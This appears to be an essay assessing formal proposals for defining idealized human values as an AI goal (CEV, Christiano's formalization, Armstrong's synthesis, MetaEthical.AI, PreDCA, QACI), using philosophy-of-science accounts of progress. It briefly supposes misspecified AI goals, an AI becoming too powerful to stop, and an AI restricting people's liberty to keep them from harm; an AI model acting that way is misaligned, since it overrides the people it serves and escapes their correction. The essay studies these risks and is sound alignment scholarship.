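# Criteria for judging progress on formal specifications of idealized values

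## What the proposals try to define, and what would count as progress

A person's idealized values are what that person would value after some improvement of their knowledge, reasoning or reflection. Moral philosophers have worked with the notion for decades. Its closest precursors, according to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, include the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Goodman and the "ideal advisor" theories of Harsanyi and Railton. AI researchers took it up because they wanted a goal for a machine far more capable than its makers and doubted that anyone could write a good one down directly. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such a machine do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. A few researchers have since tried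 to define something of this kind in mathematical or nearly mathematical terms. They disagree about whether this work has made progress, partly because they have never agreed on what would count as progress.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B, and in that sense B is what he wants. People reason this way all the time without noticing. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you have imagined what your friend would ask for if they knew what you know.

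Every proposal for defining idealized values has to specify whose values count (humankind's, in Yudkowsky's proposal), which improvements to make to those people, and how to combine the results. All three are easy in the box case because only Fred's values count, he needs to learn only one fact, and there is nothing to combine. Combining becomes a problem if Fred and his sister must share one box, and box A turns out to hold their grandmother's letters. Once both know everything about the boxes, Fred wants the diamond and his sister wants the letters. More information will not end the disagreement, so someone has to choose a rule for combining their wishes. Yudkowsky proposed a loose rule of weighing the strength of wishes as well as their number, so that a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused one in 60%.

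Choosing the improvements causes at least as much trouble, because few cases depend on a single fact. Yudkowsky also imagines a Fred who has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want the killing in the relevant sense. That may well be right, but Fred was not missing a fact about Steve. The conclusion depends on ranking his ideals above his hatred, and another theorist could rank them differently. Arbital sorts the improvements into more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control, and concedes that the last raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. A definition that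 includes arguments must also separate those that persuade because they are good from stimuli that merely rewire the listener.

### Why a procedure and not a list

Writing down the good things and having the machine pursue them would be simpler, but dangerous if the list is wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the worry behind most of this literature, that a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. Short lists fail crudely. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

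Adding more values to the list only delays the failure. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks program such a machine. They would have included a glorious death in battle, and their descendants would have been bound by it. A modern programmer who enters "liberal democratic values" has the same problem if further discussion would make them want to change the definition even slightly. If the Greeks had noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, they could have asked the machine to work out what to value instead of giving it a fixed list.

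The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. It gives an AI a procedure that determines what is valuable, rather than a list of valuable things. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with direct specification and notes that it typically appeals to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, oppose a single target of either sort. They reject any one idealized conception of the good life and would let users and communities decide what their AI systems pursue.

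A drawback of indirect normativity is that nobody can inspect the values a procedure would produce until somebody carries it out. If the values were written as a list, anyone could read it, object to a line about dying in battle and strike it out.

### What a formal specification is

A formal specification of idealized values is a function whose inputs are data about people and the world. Yudkowsky suggests that for Fred these might include a complete readout of his brain state and facts such as which box holds the diamond. The function's output is a ranking of outcomes or a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. The specification counts as formal if it determines a single output given the inputs and unlimited computation.

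The shortest statement of the idea comes from Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an entry that belongs to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control. It defines a function

U : [possible worlds] → ℝ

where U(w) is how good I would judge the world w to be if I had first gone through an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action a that makes the expected value of U as large as possible, given that it does a. In Fred's case U is higher for the world in which he opens box B, although his spoken request ranks the two worlds the other way round. The entry also offers a variant, U′, which scores actions directly. This hands over to the reflective process two further questions: how likely each world is, and what exactly it means to condition on doing a.

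The notation is exact, but it leaves the "idealized process of reflection" imprecise, and nearly all the difficulty lies in specifying that process. Yudkowsky's paper has the same gap. He calls the missing procedure "the dynamic", describes its working as "something complicated", and warns that naming a procedure does not make it do its job. The same name could be given to a process that pictures Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) went further. It offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a "not terrible" goal, meaning one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if pursued without restriction. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

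Choosing a utility function as the output assumes that a person's values fit on one numerical scale. If they don't, there is no U to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies four theses behind current work on alignment, including the thesis that an AI serving several people should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences, and finds that most approaches rely on at least two of the four.

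### Why progress is hard to judge

Nobody can run any of these definitions. Arbital acknowledges that we cannot carry out the extrapolation and so must remain uncertain of its result. Even if we could, nobody has a list of correct answers to check the output against. A bad definition can therefore remain in the literature for twenty years and still be hard to tell from a good one.

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan made a similar charge against science as most philosophers describe it. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) argued that it is irrational to adopt a goal that we do not know how to achieve, could not recognize if we had achieved it, and could not even tell whether we were approaching. He was writing about the goal of finding true theories. The objection seems to apply even more strongly to idealized values, since physicists can at least run experiments.

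The best reply concedes part of the charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) distinguishes goals that people can approach but never reach, such as moral perfection, from goals that nobody can even approach, such as walking to the moon. The entry also distinguishes real progress from indicators of progress, and holds that Laudan demands too much, because people can rationally keep a goal if there are reasonable indicators of progress towards it. The question for idealized values is therefore whether any such indicators exist, and four accounts of progress in science suggest where to look for them.

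### Four accounts of scientific progress

The obvious thought is that science progresses by getting closer to the truth. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, sets out the formal version, in which a number Tr(T, C\*) between 0 and 1 measures how well a theory T matches the complete truth C\*. Since nobody knows C\*, scientists have to work with an estimate,

ExTr(T, E) = Σᵢ Pr(Cᵢ | E) · Tr(T, Cᵢ),

which averages the match over every possible truth Cᵢ, weighted by its probability on the evidence E. Transferred to idealized values, C\* would be the right values and E would be whatever evidence bears on them. The formula is sound and does little work, because researchers lack exactly the E that would set the probabilities. The four accounts below ask for less, or for something else.

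*What is Scientific Progress?* (Bird 2007) argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge. Knowledge requires truth, belief and justification, so lucky guesses do not count. Bird's example is René Blondlot, who believed in "N-rays" because of hopelessly unreliable observations. Even if N-rays had turned out to exist, Blondlot would have made no progress. By this standard, proving that a definition has a stated property is progress, and so is proving that no definition can have a certain set of properties. A new definition contributes only through what people come to know about it. Even one that happened to capture human values perfectly would not count as progress until somebody had grounds for thinking that it did. This strict standard suits the purpose, since nobody should give a powerful machine a goal based on a lucky guess.

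Laudan measures progress by problems solved. A theory solves a problem when, together with the starting conditions, it entails a description of the situation that posed the problem. This doesn't require deciding whether the theory is true. Some problems are conceptual, such as an inconsistency within a theory or a clash with another theory, and solving one can count as much as explaining an observation. Of the accounts of progress, this one best suits a field without experiments. Replacing an undefined term with a defined one would count, and so would repairing a mismatch between a definition and the idea behind it. The account's weakness is that researchers in a tradition decide what counts as a problem. Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and Bird objects that a theory explaining how it does so would solve Oresme's problem without making any progress. Researchers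 can also improve their tradition's record by declaring an unsolved problem a pseudo-problem. Both weaknesses are serious risks for a handful of researchers who set their own questions.

Dellsén (2021) argues in *Understanding scientific progress* that progress consists in public results that enable people to understand more, where understanding a thing means grasping an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what. For example, the acceleration of a weight on a spring depends on its mass, the stiffness of the spring and how far it has been pulled, but not on its volume, and adding friction makes the model more accurate. For idealized values, the counterpart would be knowing how the output of an idealization procedure changes if Fred hears the arguments in a different order, or if intense minority wishes weigh more. An impossibility theorem can provide this knowledge, and so can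 a crude approximation that actually runs, since Dellsén allows deliberate simplifications to increase understanding. He also distinguishes what constitutes progress from what promotes it. A new concept that later enables someone to state a better theory promotes progress without being an instance of it. This distinction matters for any claim that work on idealized values has been valuable because of what it did for other research.

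Lakatos judged whole sequences of theories. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a research programme has a hard core that its members refuse to give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when problems arise. It is progressive if each new theory predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true, as when Halley's comet returned where and when Halley had calculated. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain events after they happen. In the work on idealized values, the hard core is roughly that an AI should aim at what improved people would value, and the belt consists of particular choices about which improvements to make and how to combine the results. This work has no comparable events to predict, so the nearest equivalent to a successful prediction is a new proposal that settles questions its predecessor left open,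 including some that its author did not design it to settle. As an example of degeneration, Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* describes theorists who remove a contradiction by a "linguistic reinterpretation" that lowers the content of the theory. Answering each objection to a proposal by inserting "suitably" before "informed" would lower its content in the same way. Lakatos's verdicts come in degrees and can be reversed, so a decade without progress would count against a programme but would not be enough to end it.

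### Four demands on a test

None of these accounts fully applies to a subject without observations, but together they show two requirements for a usable test of progress. A proposal must be able to fail the test, or passing it is not evidence of progress. Researchers must also be able to apply the test without already knowing the right values, so it can't directly measure how close a proposal is to the truth.

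A test of progress must also be hard to pass with empty work. Publication and citation counts are poor tests because a much-cited paper has influenced its readers but may have misled them. Empty work is a real danger in this field, and Yudkowsky himself warned that arguing about what a machine should want is "easy, fun, and distracting". Finally, the test must measure progress toward finding a goal that a powerful AI could safely have. Dellsén mentions a correlation between births outside Berlin's hospitals and the number of storks around the city, which is knowledge but explains nothing. A theorem about preference orderings can likewise be true without helping to find such a goal.

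The demands pull against one another. Whether a definition leaves any term undefined is a question with a clear answer, and a fully worked-out version of the potted plant would pass. Whether the world would go well under the definition is the question that matters most, and nobody can answer it without knowing a good deal about the right values already. A test is therefore likely to be strong on some demands and weak on others, and there are seven candidates:

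1. Definiteness is the degree to which a proposal fixes an answer, with no undefined terms or free choices left.
2. Adequacy is the degree to which the formal definition matches the informal idea it was meant to capture.
3. Proven properties are features, stated in advance as desirable, that someone has shown a definition to have.
4. Impossibility theorems prove that no definition can have all of a stated set of properties.
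5. Runnable approximations are procedures that people can carry out now and whose distance from the ideal definition they can bound or at least estimate.
6. Agreement among researchers is convergence, by people who began with different views, on the same definition or the same verdict about one.
7. Usefulness to other research is the difference that the work has made to problems outside the attempt to define idealized values.

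## Definiteness: how much each proposal pins down

To test how definite a proposal is, suppose two programmers with unlimited computing power and every fact about the world each write the program the proposal describes. If the proposal is fully definite, their programs will always rank outcomes in the same order. Otherwise, each programmer has to fill the gaps by judgment, and the rankings may differ.

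### What to count

An undefined term is a word or symbol used where a function is needed, such as "the dynamic" in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A free choice is a point where the author offers several definite options without choosing one, or leaves a number unset. An assumed input is something the proposal takes as given, such as a complete physical model of the world, a readout of a brain or unlimited computation.

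A proposal is less definite when it contains undefined terms or leaves choices open. Requiring an input doesn't make it less definite, just as the formula for the area of a circle is precise even though it needs a radius. But an input can itself depend on an undefined term. A readout of Fred's brain is a proper input because there is a fact about what state his brain is in, but a list of the concepts Fred thinks with may not be, because two scientists who agreed about every atom in his head could still draw up different lists.

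The number of gaps in a proposal is a poor measure of its definiteness by itself. "Do the right thing" contains one undefined term, while a long formalization may contain a dozen, because an author discovers that a function is missing only after writing down enough to need it. How much each gap leaves open matters more. Some missing pieces have only a name, while others have stated requirements or a tentative definition that a programmer could already use.

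### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wrote that to find out what humanity wants, the programmers need a starting procedure that is "well-defined in an engineering sense", but his 2004 paper does not contain one. The paper explains four improvements without giving a rule for any of them: knowing more, thinking faster, growing up together, and being more the people we wish we were. Yudkowsky declares, arbitrarily by his own account, that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter. Growing up together requires predicting how people would influence one another, which he concedes is probably intractable.

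The paper comes closest to mathematics with three quantities. Spread measures how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle measures how far they contradict themselves, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. As any of these grows, the AI has less license to act, and that license shrinks faster for positive steps than for vetoes. If there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill everyone's life with them. Yudkowsky calls the quantities ad hoc, gives no formula for them, and doesn't say how quickly they should reduce the AI's license to act. Later in the paper he decides that the rules using them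 describe a pleasant world the procedure might choose, and that they belong in the starting procedure only if they don't obstruct its later revision.

Even with a formula, what Fred "really wants" would depend on the hardware. Spread includes outcomes that are too hard to compute as well as those that are random or unknown, so a faster machine would find less of it. Yudkowsky also noticed that the procedure predicts the future in order to decide what to do, but its decisions will largely shape that future. He had not settled on an order of evaluation that would prevent an infinite recursion.

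Yudkowsky's defense is that the programmers do not need to get the procedure exactly right, because a satisfactory one could work out which procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that. If every reasonable starting point led to the same final procedure, most of the gaps would be harmless. But he allows that different starting points may lead to different self-consistent end points, in which case the programmers' guesses would decide the outcome. Nobody knows which would happen, and finding out would require at least one working procedure to start from.

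Yudkowsky declared the paper obsolete in its own text and said he might scrap the idea in 2005. He kept it, but later recommended it only for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident they can align it on complicated targets. As of 2026, the dynamic still has only a name and a set of requirements.

### A simulated person who writes the answer

Christiano's formalization of April 2012 does not describe ideal reflection at all. It defines a person who does the reflecting. The construction starts with a record D of what a real person in a closed setting perceives and does. Then

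H = the simplest program that reproduces D

U = the utility function that H writes down in the environment E

where E is a simulated setting that favors careful thought and puts vast computing power at H's disposal. "Simplest" has a technical meaning, roughly the shortest program on some fixed universal computer. Every piece is an ordinary mathematical object, so U has a definite value although no physical computer could calculate it.

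CEV's undefined terms no longer need definitions, because the simulated person, H, can settle them. H decides what counts as a good argument, how far to take self-improvement and how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. The remaining gaps are choices a programmer could make: whose behavior to record and for how long, which universal computer to use, and what to put in the environment. These choices may still matter a great deal. Changing the universal computer alters the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, but that can decide between two models that fit the same finite record. A different person might also write a very different U.

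One worry is that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of H would not be a person at all. Christiano replies that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a damaged model soon makes predictions that conflict with the observations and can be ruled out. This reply holds for the circumstances covered by D, the record of observations, but H would spend most of its simulated life in circumstances that D does not cover.

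Christiano has since described the modeling of a recorded person as mostly superseded. He thinks the other half of the construction, which looks at what a person would actually do in a favorable environment, is probably more important. The proposal led to other research, but the 2012 text now seems to serve more as a point of comparison for newer definitions than as a project that anyone is developing.

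### Values read out of a brain

Christiano's definition specifies an output without explaining what a value is. Two proposals from 2019 do explain this and locate values in the brain, but they differ greatly in how they treat precision.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published an agenda for constructing a utility function U_H for one person at about one moment. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons that someone makes inside a mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The procedure infers preferences that the person holds but isn't thinking about by using hypothetical questions brief enough not to change the person's mind. It weights each preference by its intensity. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarizes the remaining steps as sorting the preferences by level, with preferences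 about preferences above preferences about the world, and combining them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level. The result is a utility function over histories of the world.

Armstrong left many of these steps open on purpose. He wanted an approximate idea for every step before finishing any of them, and he hoped the remaining degrees of freedom would not matter much. An invented example suggests that they can. Fred is choosing among four houses. He wants to live near his sister, which only house A allows, and he wants quiet, which houses B and C offer. The wish for quiet has 1.1 times the weight. The procedure has to put these preferences on a common scale before adding them up, and Armstrong does not specify how. If each preference runs from 0 for the worst house to 1 for the best, A scores 1 and the quiet houses score 1.1, so the procedure selects a quiet house. If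 the procedure instead divides each preference by its standard deviation across the four houses, A scores 1/0.433, or about 2.31, and the quiet houses score 1.1/0.5, or 2.2, so it selects A.

Armstrong could accept this. He hoped that every reasonable version of the synthesis would avoid disasters, because a strong preference against killing everyone would dominate under any sensible scaling. The free choices would then affect where Fred lives but not whether he survives.

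A larger gap is in the step from partial preferences to full ones that compare all possible worlds. Armstrong at first expected standard machine learning to handle this step, but agreed that it was not yet up to it when a reader raised the case of someone who values the existence of happy conscious experiences. Extending that preference to every possible world requires deciding which arrangements of matter are having such experiences, and nobody knows how to do that. Armstrong assigned the problem to an earlier step, symbol grounding, which connects the symbols in a person's head with things in the world, but the agenda does not solve it there. He also set aside self-referential preferences and the question of how to combine different people's utility functions. He gave the route a chance of somewhat over 10%, and the document is still labeled a first public draft.

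June Ku aimed for precision from the start and released MetaEthical.AI, a definition written as set-theoretic code. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines it. The inputs are causal models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The first task is to find the decision algorithm a brain is running. A candidate consists of an algorithm and a translation from brain states into the algorithm's states. It qualifies only if letting the brain run and then translating gives the same decision as translating first and then letting the algorithm run. Of the candidates that qualify, the definition selects the one that best compresses the brain's behavior, holds coherent probabilities, pursues its own goals effectively and explains as much as possible.

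The idealization procedure covers all possible continuations of the person. It weights each one by how likely it is, how well it satisfies the person's own standards for forming values, and how far it remains the same agent. A social welfare function, which is a rule for combining rankings, merges the utility functions of these continuations into one for the person. A social welfare function then merges the results for different people.

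This leaves few terms undefined, although choosing the algorithm that "best" meets several standards requires weighting them, and facts about the brain don't determine the weights. Writing out the definition also exposed a mistake. The social welfare function ranked outcomes from best to worst. A reader asked how the AI should choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The ranking couldn't settle this because it didn't show how much better one outcome was than another. Ku accepted the point and planned to rank lotteries over outcomes instead.

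The same reader noticed that the compromise shifts when people come to treat two outcomes as one, so the answer depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. Ku took that division as given, perhaps by an oracle. It is probably an undefined term rather than an input, for the same reason as the list of Fred's concepts. Nobody could have found either problem in a procedure described as "something complicated". Ku called the details an initial prototype, gave a less technical talk about them in April 2021, and seems to have published no successor.

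### Finding the user in the physics

Ku's definition starts with brains that someone has already identified. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (2022), short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, also specifies how the AI identifies the humans whose values it should follow. It uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains it, even when it is unsure which probabilities to use. In this theory, a hypothesis about the universe determines which programs are running in it, and some of those programs are agents. A precursor of the AI is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, since such a hypothesis probably describes a hostile simulation. It then decides which precursors are human and follows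 a combination of their utility functions.

The most definite part of PreDCA is a measure of how well a program G serves a utility function U. With logarithms to base 2,

g(G | U) = −log Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as G's own policy]

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, then g is 10. The probability that U is G's utility function is proportional to 2 raised to the power g(G | U) − K(U), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. For a more complicated U to be equally probable, G must therefore be correspondingly more competent by U's standard. Without subtracting K(U), even a table would count as highly competent under a utility function that rewards being exactly that table.

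The informal version of the protocol doesn't specify the distribution that supplies the formula's random policies. Suppose it is uniform over all sequences of actions. One possible utility function gives 1 for acting exactly as this particular brain would act and 0 for anything else. Describing this function takes many bits, but that number is fixed, while its g grows with every further action. Over a long enough life, it might score higher than every ordinary account of what the person wants, since no real person pursues an ordinary goal without error. A reader raised this possibility but wasn't sure it was a serious problem. Whether it is depends on the distribution.

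Other parts of the proposal are less definite. Kosoy had no concrete plan for the classifier that separates humans from hostile precursors, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. The definition of a precursor may fail on a hypothesis that already implies the precursor creates the AI. The utility function is somewhat ambiguous when a person is not perfectly competent, though Kosoy thought an arbitrary rule could probably resolve this. The proposal might combine utility functions through a weighted aggregate or a vote among hypotheses.

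In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, described it as hypothesized, and judged that most of the work remained. One conjecture there, which bears directly on definiteness, was roughly that the right sort of optimal policy determines essentially one utility function. A reader commented that changing the utilities in situations the policy never reaches leaves the policy optimal. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and proposed repairs. Like Ku's ranking, the conjecture was exact enough for a reader to refute it in a comment.

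This line of work is active. ALTER (2025), an Israeli organization that had worked with Kosoy's team, reported that the team had become a separate organization with new support. Kosoy has recently produced lectures on the agenda and papers on learning theory, including one on learners that may give several answers at once. The papers build foundations but do not directly fill PreDCA's gaps. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy wrote that there are still more open problems ready for work than researchers.

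### A question file and an answer file

QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, returns to Christiano's idea of letting a person write the answer. It comes from Orthogonal, an organization that works on giving AI systems mathematically defined goals. *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson, 2023) sets out the mathematics. A real person finds a question in a computer file, works on it for some interval and saves an answer in another file. The definition uses the answer the person would have saved if the question file had held different text. This makes it possible to put any question to the person, and the suggested opening is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The answer is a piece of mathematics whose value is a function that scores each of the AI's possible actions between 0 and 1.

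Nobody needs to reconstruct a person from a record of behavior here, because the definition refers to whoever was sitting at the computer. The price is that it must locate the two files in a universe described only by its physics, and most of the mathematics serves this purpose. It considers pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a state of the world into the contents of the file, b, and everything else, τ. Program g puts a state of the world back together, so g(b′, τ) is the world with the text b′ in the file. Simpler pairs count for more, and each also counts in proportion to

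SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (R(g) + R(f))

in slightly simplified notation. The numerator measures how much history the actual world ω shares with the altered one, and the denominator is the combined running time of the two programs.

In a search over programs, a program could make up the contents of an answer file instead of finding a real one. To prevent this, each answer carries a signature that a function called ExpensiveHash computes from the question and the answer. Computing the signature is supposed to take more time than f and g have, so that they have to read it from the world.

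Leake and Persson believed that they had filled in most of the critical details, and they acknowledged the ones still missing. They state requirements for ExpensiveHash but do not define it. It must be feasible for people to compute but infeasible for the AI, however clever its method. They suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to a classical one. Whether any function qualifies therefore depends on facts about the AI, so mathematics alone will not complete the definition. EvalMath, which turns the text of the answer into a function, requires a formal language, which they do not specify.

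In Leake and Persson's notation, a question mark over the definition sign means "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". It appears twice, both times on the rule that merges scoring functions from different hypotheses about where the files are. The rule might average the scoring functions or use a bargaining method that makes it harder for them to threaten one another. The physics is a sketch based on a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized computer for which some input would reproduce our universe.

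The 2023 post still seems to be the most complete statement of the mathematics. In March 2026, Leake's author page still listed Leake as head of research at Orthogonal.

### Whether definiteness rose

| Proposal | Undefined terms | Free choices | Assumed inputs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEV (2004) | The dynamic; spread, muddle and distance; strength of a wish | Discount rates; thresholds for acting; order of evaluation | Brain readouts or approximate models; the AI's knowledge of the world | Dynamic still undefined |
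| Christiano's formalization (2012) | None of importance | Person and record; universal computer; simulated environment | Unlimited computation; the record itself | A point of comparison |
| Armstrong's synthesis (2019) | Symbol grounding; extension to all worlds; self-referential preferences | Common scale; choice of questions; length of the "moment" | Perfect brain model; knowledge of the universe; unlimited computation | Public draft |
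| MetaEthical.AI (2019) | Division of the world into outcomes | Exchange rate among standards; treatment of lotteries | Full causal model of world and brains; unlimited computation | Prototype, with a talk in 2021 |
| PreDCA (2022) | Classifier of precursors; "precursor" in some cases | Distribution of random policies; aggregate or vote; handling of ambiguity | Prior over universes; unlimited computation | Renamed; team at work on foundations |
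| QACI (2023) | ExpensiveHash; EvalMath | Merging rule; universal computer; contents of the files | Our physics among the computable universes; unlimited computation; a real person and computer | Few signs of change since 2023 |

Most of the rise in definiteness came between 2004 and 2012, and the record since then is uneven. Armstrong's agenda is deliberately less definite than a formalization seven years older. QACI has more entries in the table than Christiano's proposal, partly because it addresses the problem of locating a person in the physical world, which the earlier construction covered with the words "simplest program". QACI's entries are also mostly small, in that a competent programmer could choose a formal language for EvalMath in a week, whereas nobody could write CEV's dynamic in a year.

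Most of the six proposals are precise about something other than how to idealize a person's values. Christiano's proposal and Leake and Persson's both specify who reflects and with what tools, but leave that person to decide what good reflection is. PreDCA takes the user's utility function as it stood before the AI existed and does not improve it. Armstrong says that U_H is not an idealized distillation of what someone's preferences should be. Only Ku's proposal formalizes how a person's values are improved. Since 2012 there have therefore been several candidates for a precise goal that depends on reflection in some way, but only one prototype of a precise account of ideal reflection.

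### What delegation costs

The way people have posed the question helps explain this pattern. Bostrom asked which value we should install in a superintelligence if we could install any value. Taken literally, this has an easy but useless answer, "do what I mean", which shifts all the difficulty to the installing. The Value Definition Problem avoids this by changing the question to what people should try to get an AI to pursue, for the best chance of a good outcome, when they have not yet solved how to align it. An answer must then help people build the AI and be within the AI's abilities, as well as lead to a good outcome.

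Proposals differ in how much they delegate. Programmers might write the utility function themselves, or choose an ethical theory and have the AI learn the preferences that theory requires. CEV and Christiano's formalization leave nearly all of the content to a procedure. Telling an AI to find and follow the correct moral theory gives it more freedom still, and telling it to "do what I mean" or "be nice" gives it the most. Bostrom argues for delegating because a superintelligence would probably know better than we do, and programmers could get wrong any question they settle themselves. But the more a definition delegates, the less it specifies, and at the extreme it gives designers no guidance.

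Delegating more makes a proposal less definite about the content of the values, but it makes the output of the function less definite only when the delegate is undefined. Christiano's formalization fixes almost nothing about content, so a reader learns nothing from it about liberty or pain. But it fixes the output almost completely, because the person it delegates to is a mathematical object. CEV delegates about as much and fixes neither, because its delegate is undefined.

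"Do what I mean" has an undefined delegate. A simple count makes it look more definite than it is, with one undefined term, no free choices and a speaker for input, because the one term is the entire specification. For everyday requests, like Fred's request for box A, there is a fact about what the speaker means, and a capable AI could discover it. If someone asks Fred what should become of the galaxy, he may not mean anything in particular, and then even a very capable AI would have no fact to discover. A language model will often respond sensibly to "be nice", but that response comes from its training. A different model could behave quite differently given the same two words, so anyone who wants to know a model's goal has to look at its training.

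### Definite and still bad

A specification is easy to make definite if it doesn't have to be right. The function that gives every world the value 0 has no undefined terms. A less trivial case comes from Yudkowsky's objection to programming an AI with a list of commandments. Suppose that human motives formed a sum U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), with one term for each drive, and that the programmers copied only the first ten. The AI would have an exact goal, but that goal would omit the other 235 terms. It might restrict people's liberty to keep them from harm.

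Delegating to people does not remove the danger. Armstrong accepts that if the person is evil, U_H will be evil too, because the synthesis corrects false beliefs but leaves bad values alone. QACI also depends on the values of the people it relies on. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023), QACI's proponents argued that building an AI to maximize diamonds is harder than using QACI to align one with human values. The diamond goal requires a definition of "diamond" that still works when our understanding of physics changes, while QACI only has to identify pieces of data that a human caused. They added that if the humans in the interval were pursuing diamonds instead of human values, QACI would maximize diamonds. Defining ExpensiveHash, choosing the merging rule and filling every other gap in the table would not change this.

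## Adequacy: whether the definition captures what was meant

A fully specified proposal may still define something other than what was meant. Adequacy is the match between a definition and the informal idea behind it. It is harder to judge than definiteness because no calculation can show that a formula matches a vague idea.

### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of explication, his term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. A theorist first clarifies the old concept with examples, choosing one sense if the word has several, and then gives rules for using the new one. Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all matters of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the contexts that matter. It should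 be more exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many laws or general truths. Carnap preferred the simpler of two candidates that do well on these three criteria.

A replacement concept is often made less similar to the original so that it can be more fruitful. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and biologists adopted a concept that excludes them because it served biology better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* notes that on Carnap's view, replacements can be more or less suitable for a purpose, but none is the correct one. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems were only confusions of ordinary language. That may be a good answer in philosophy, but here the definition is meant to give a powerful AI its goal, and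 if it changes the subject, the AI will pursue something other than what was meant.

Clarifying the old concept can matter as much as defining the new one. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about when evidence "confirms" a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that "confirms" can mean either making a hypothesis probable or merely making it more probable than before, as when its probability rises from 1% to 5%. Some of Hempel's assumptions fit the first meaning and some fit the second, so separating the two meanings removes the paradox.

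"Idealized values" also covers two ideas. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, observe that moral philosophers usually want to say what makes something good for a person, while CEV is supposed to help an AI find out what is good for a person with reasonable accuracy. A procedure that gave the wrong answer in one case in a hundred would fail as an account of what makes something good, but it might be accurate enough for the AI.

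The informal idea of CEV has also changed, so a formal definition could match one version but not another. In 2004, growing up together was one of the four improvements. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* instead lists knowing everything the AI knows, thinking as fast as the AI does, and having perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. In the discussion of *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a commenter suggested that the term may have drifted from a specific proposal to a very indirect pointer.

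### A successful definition that fits badly

Computer scientists wanted to capture the idea of a problem that people can solve in practice, even for large inputs. They settled on P, the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

Polynomial time matches practical feasibility poorly in both directions. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but on an input of size 2 it needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine running a billion steps a second about forty trillion years. An algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is not polynomial, although it needs only about 22,000 steps on an input of size 100,000.

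P stayed in use because it is fruitful. Adding or multiplying polynomials, or substituting one into another, gives another polynomial, so a problem that can be solved with three runs of one polynomial-time algorithm and two runs of another is also in P. The mismatch also turned out to matter little, since most natural problems known to be in P have algorithms that take roughly n³ steps or fewer.

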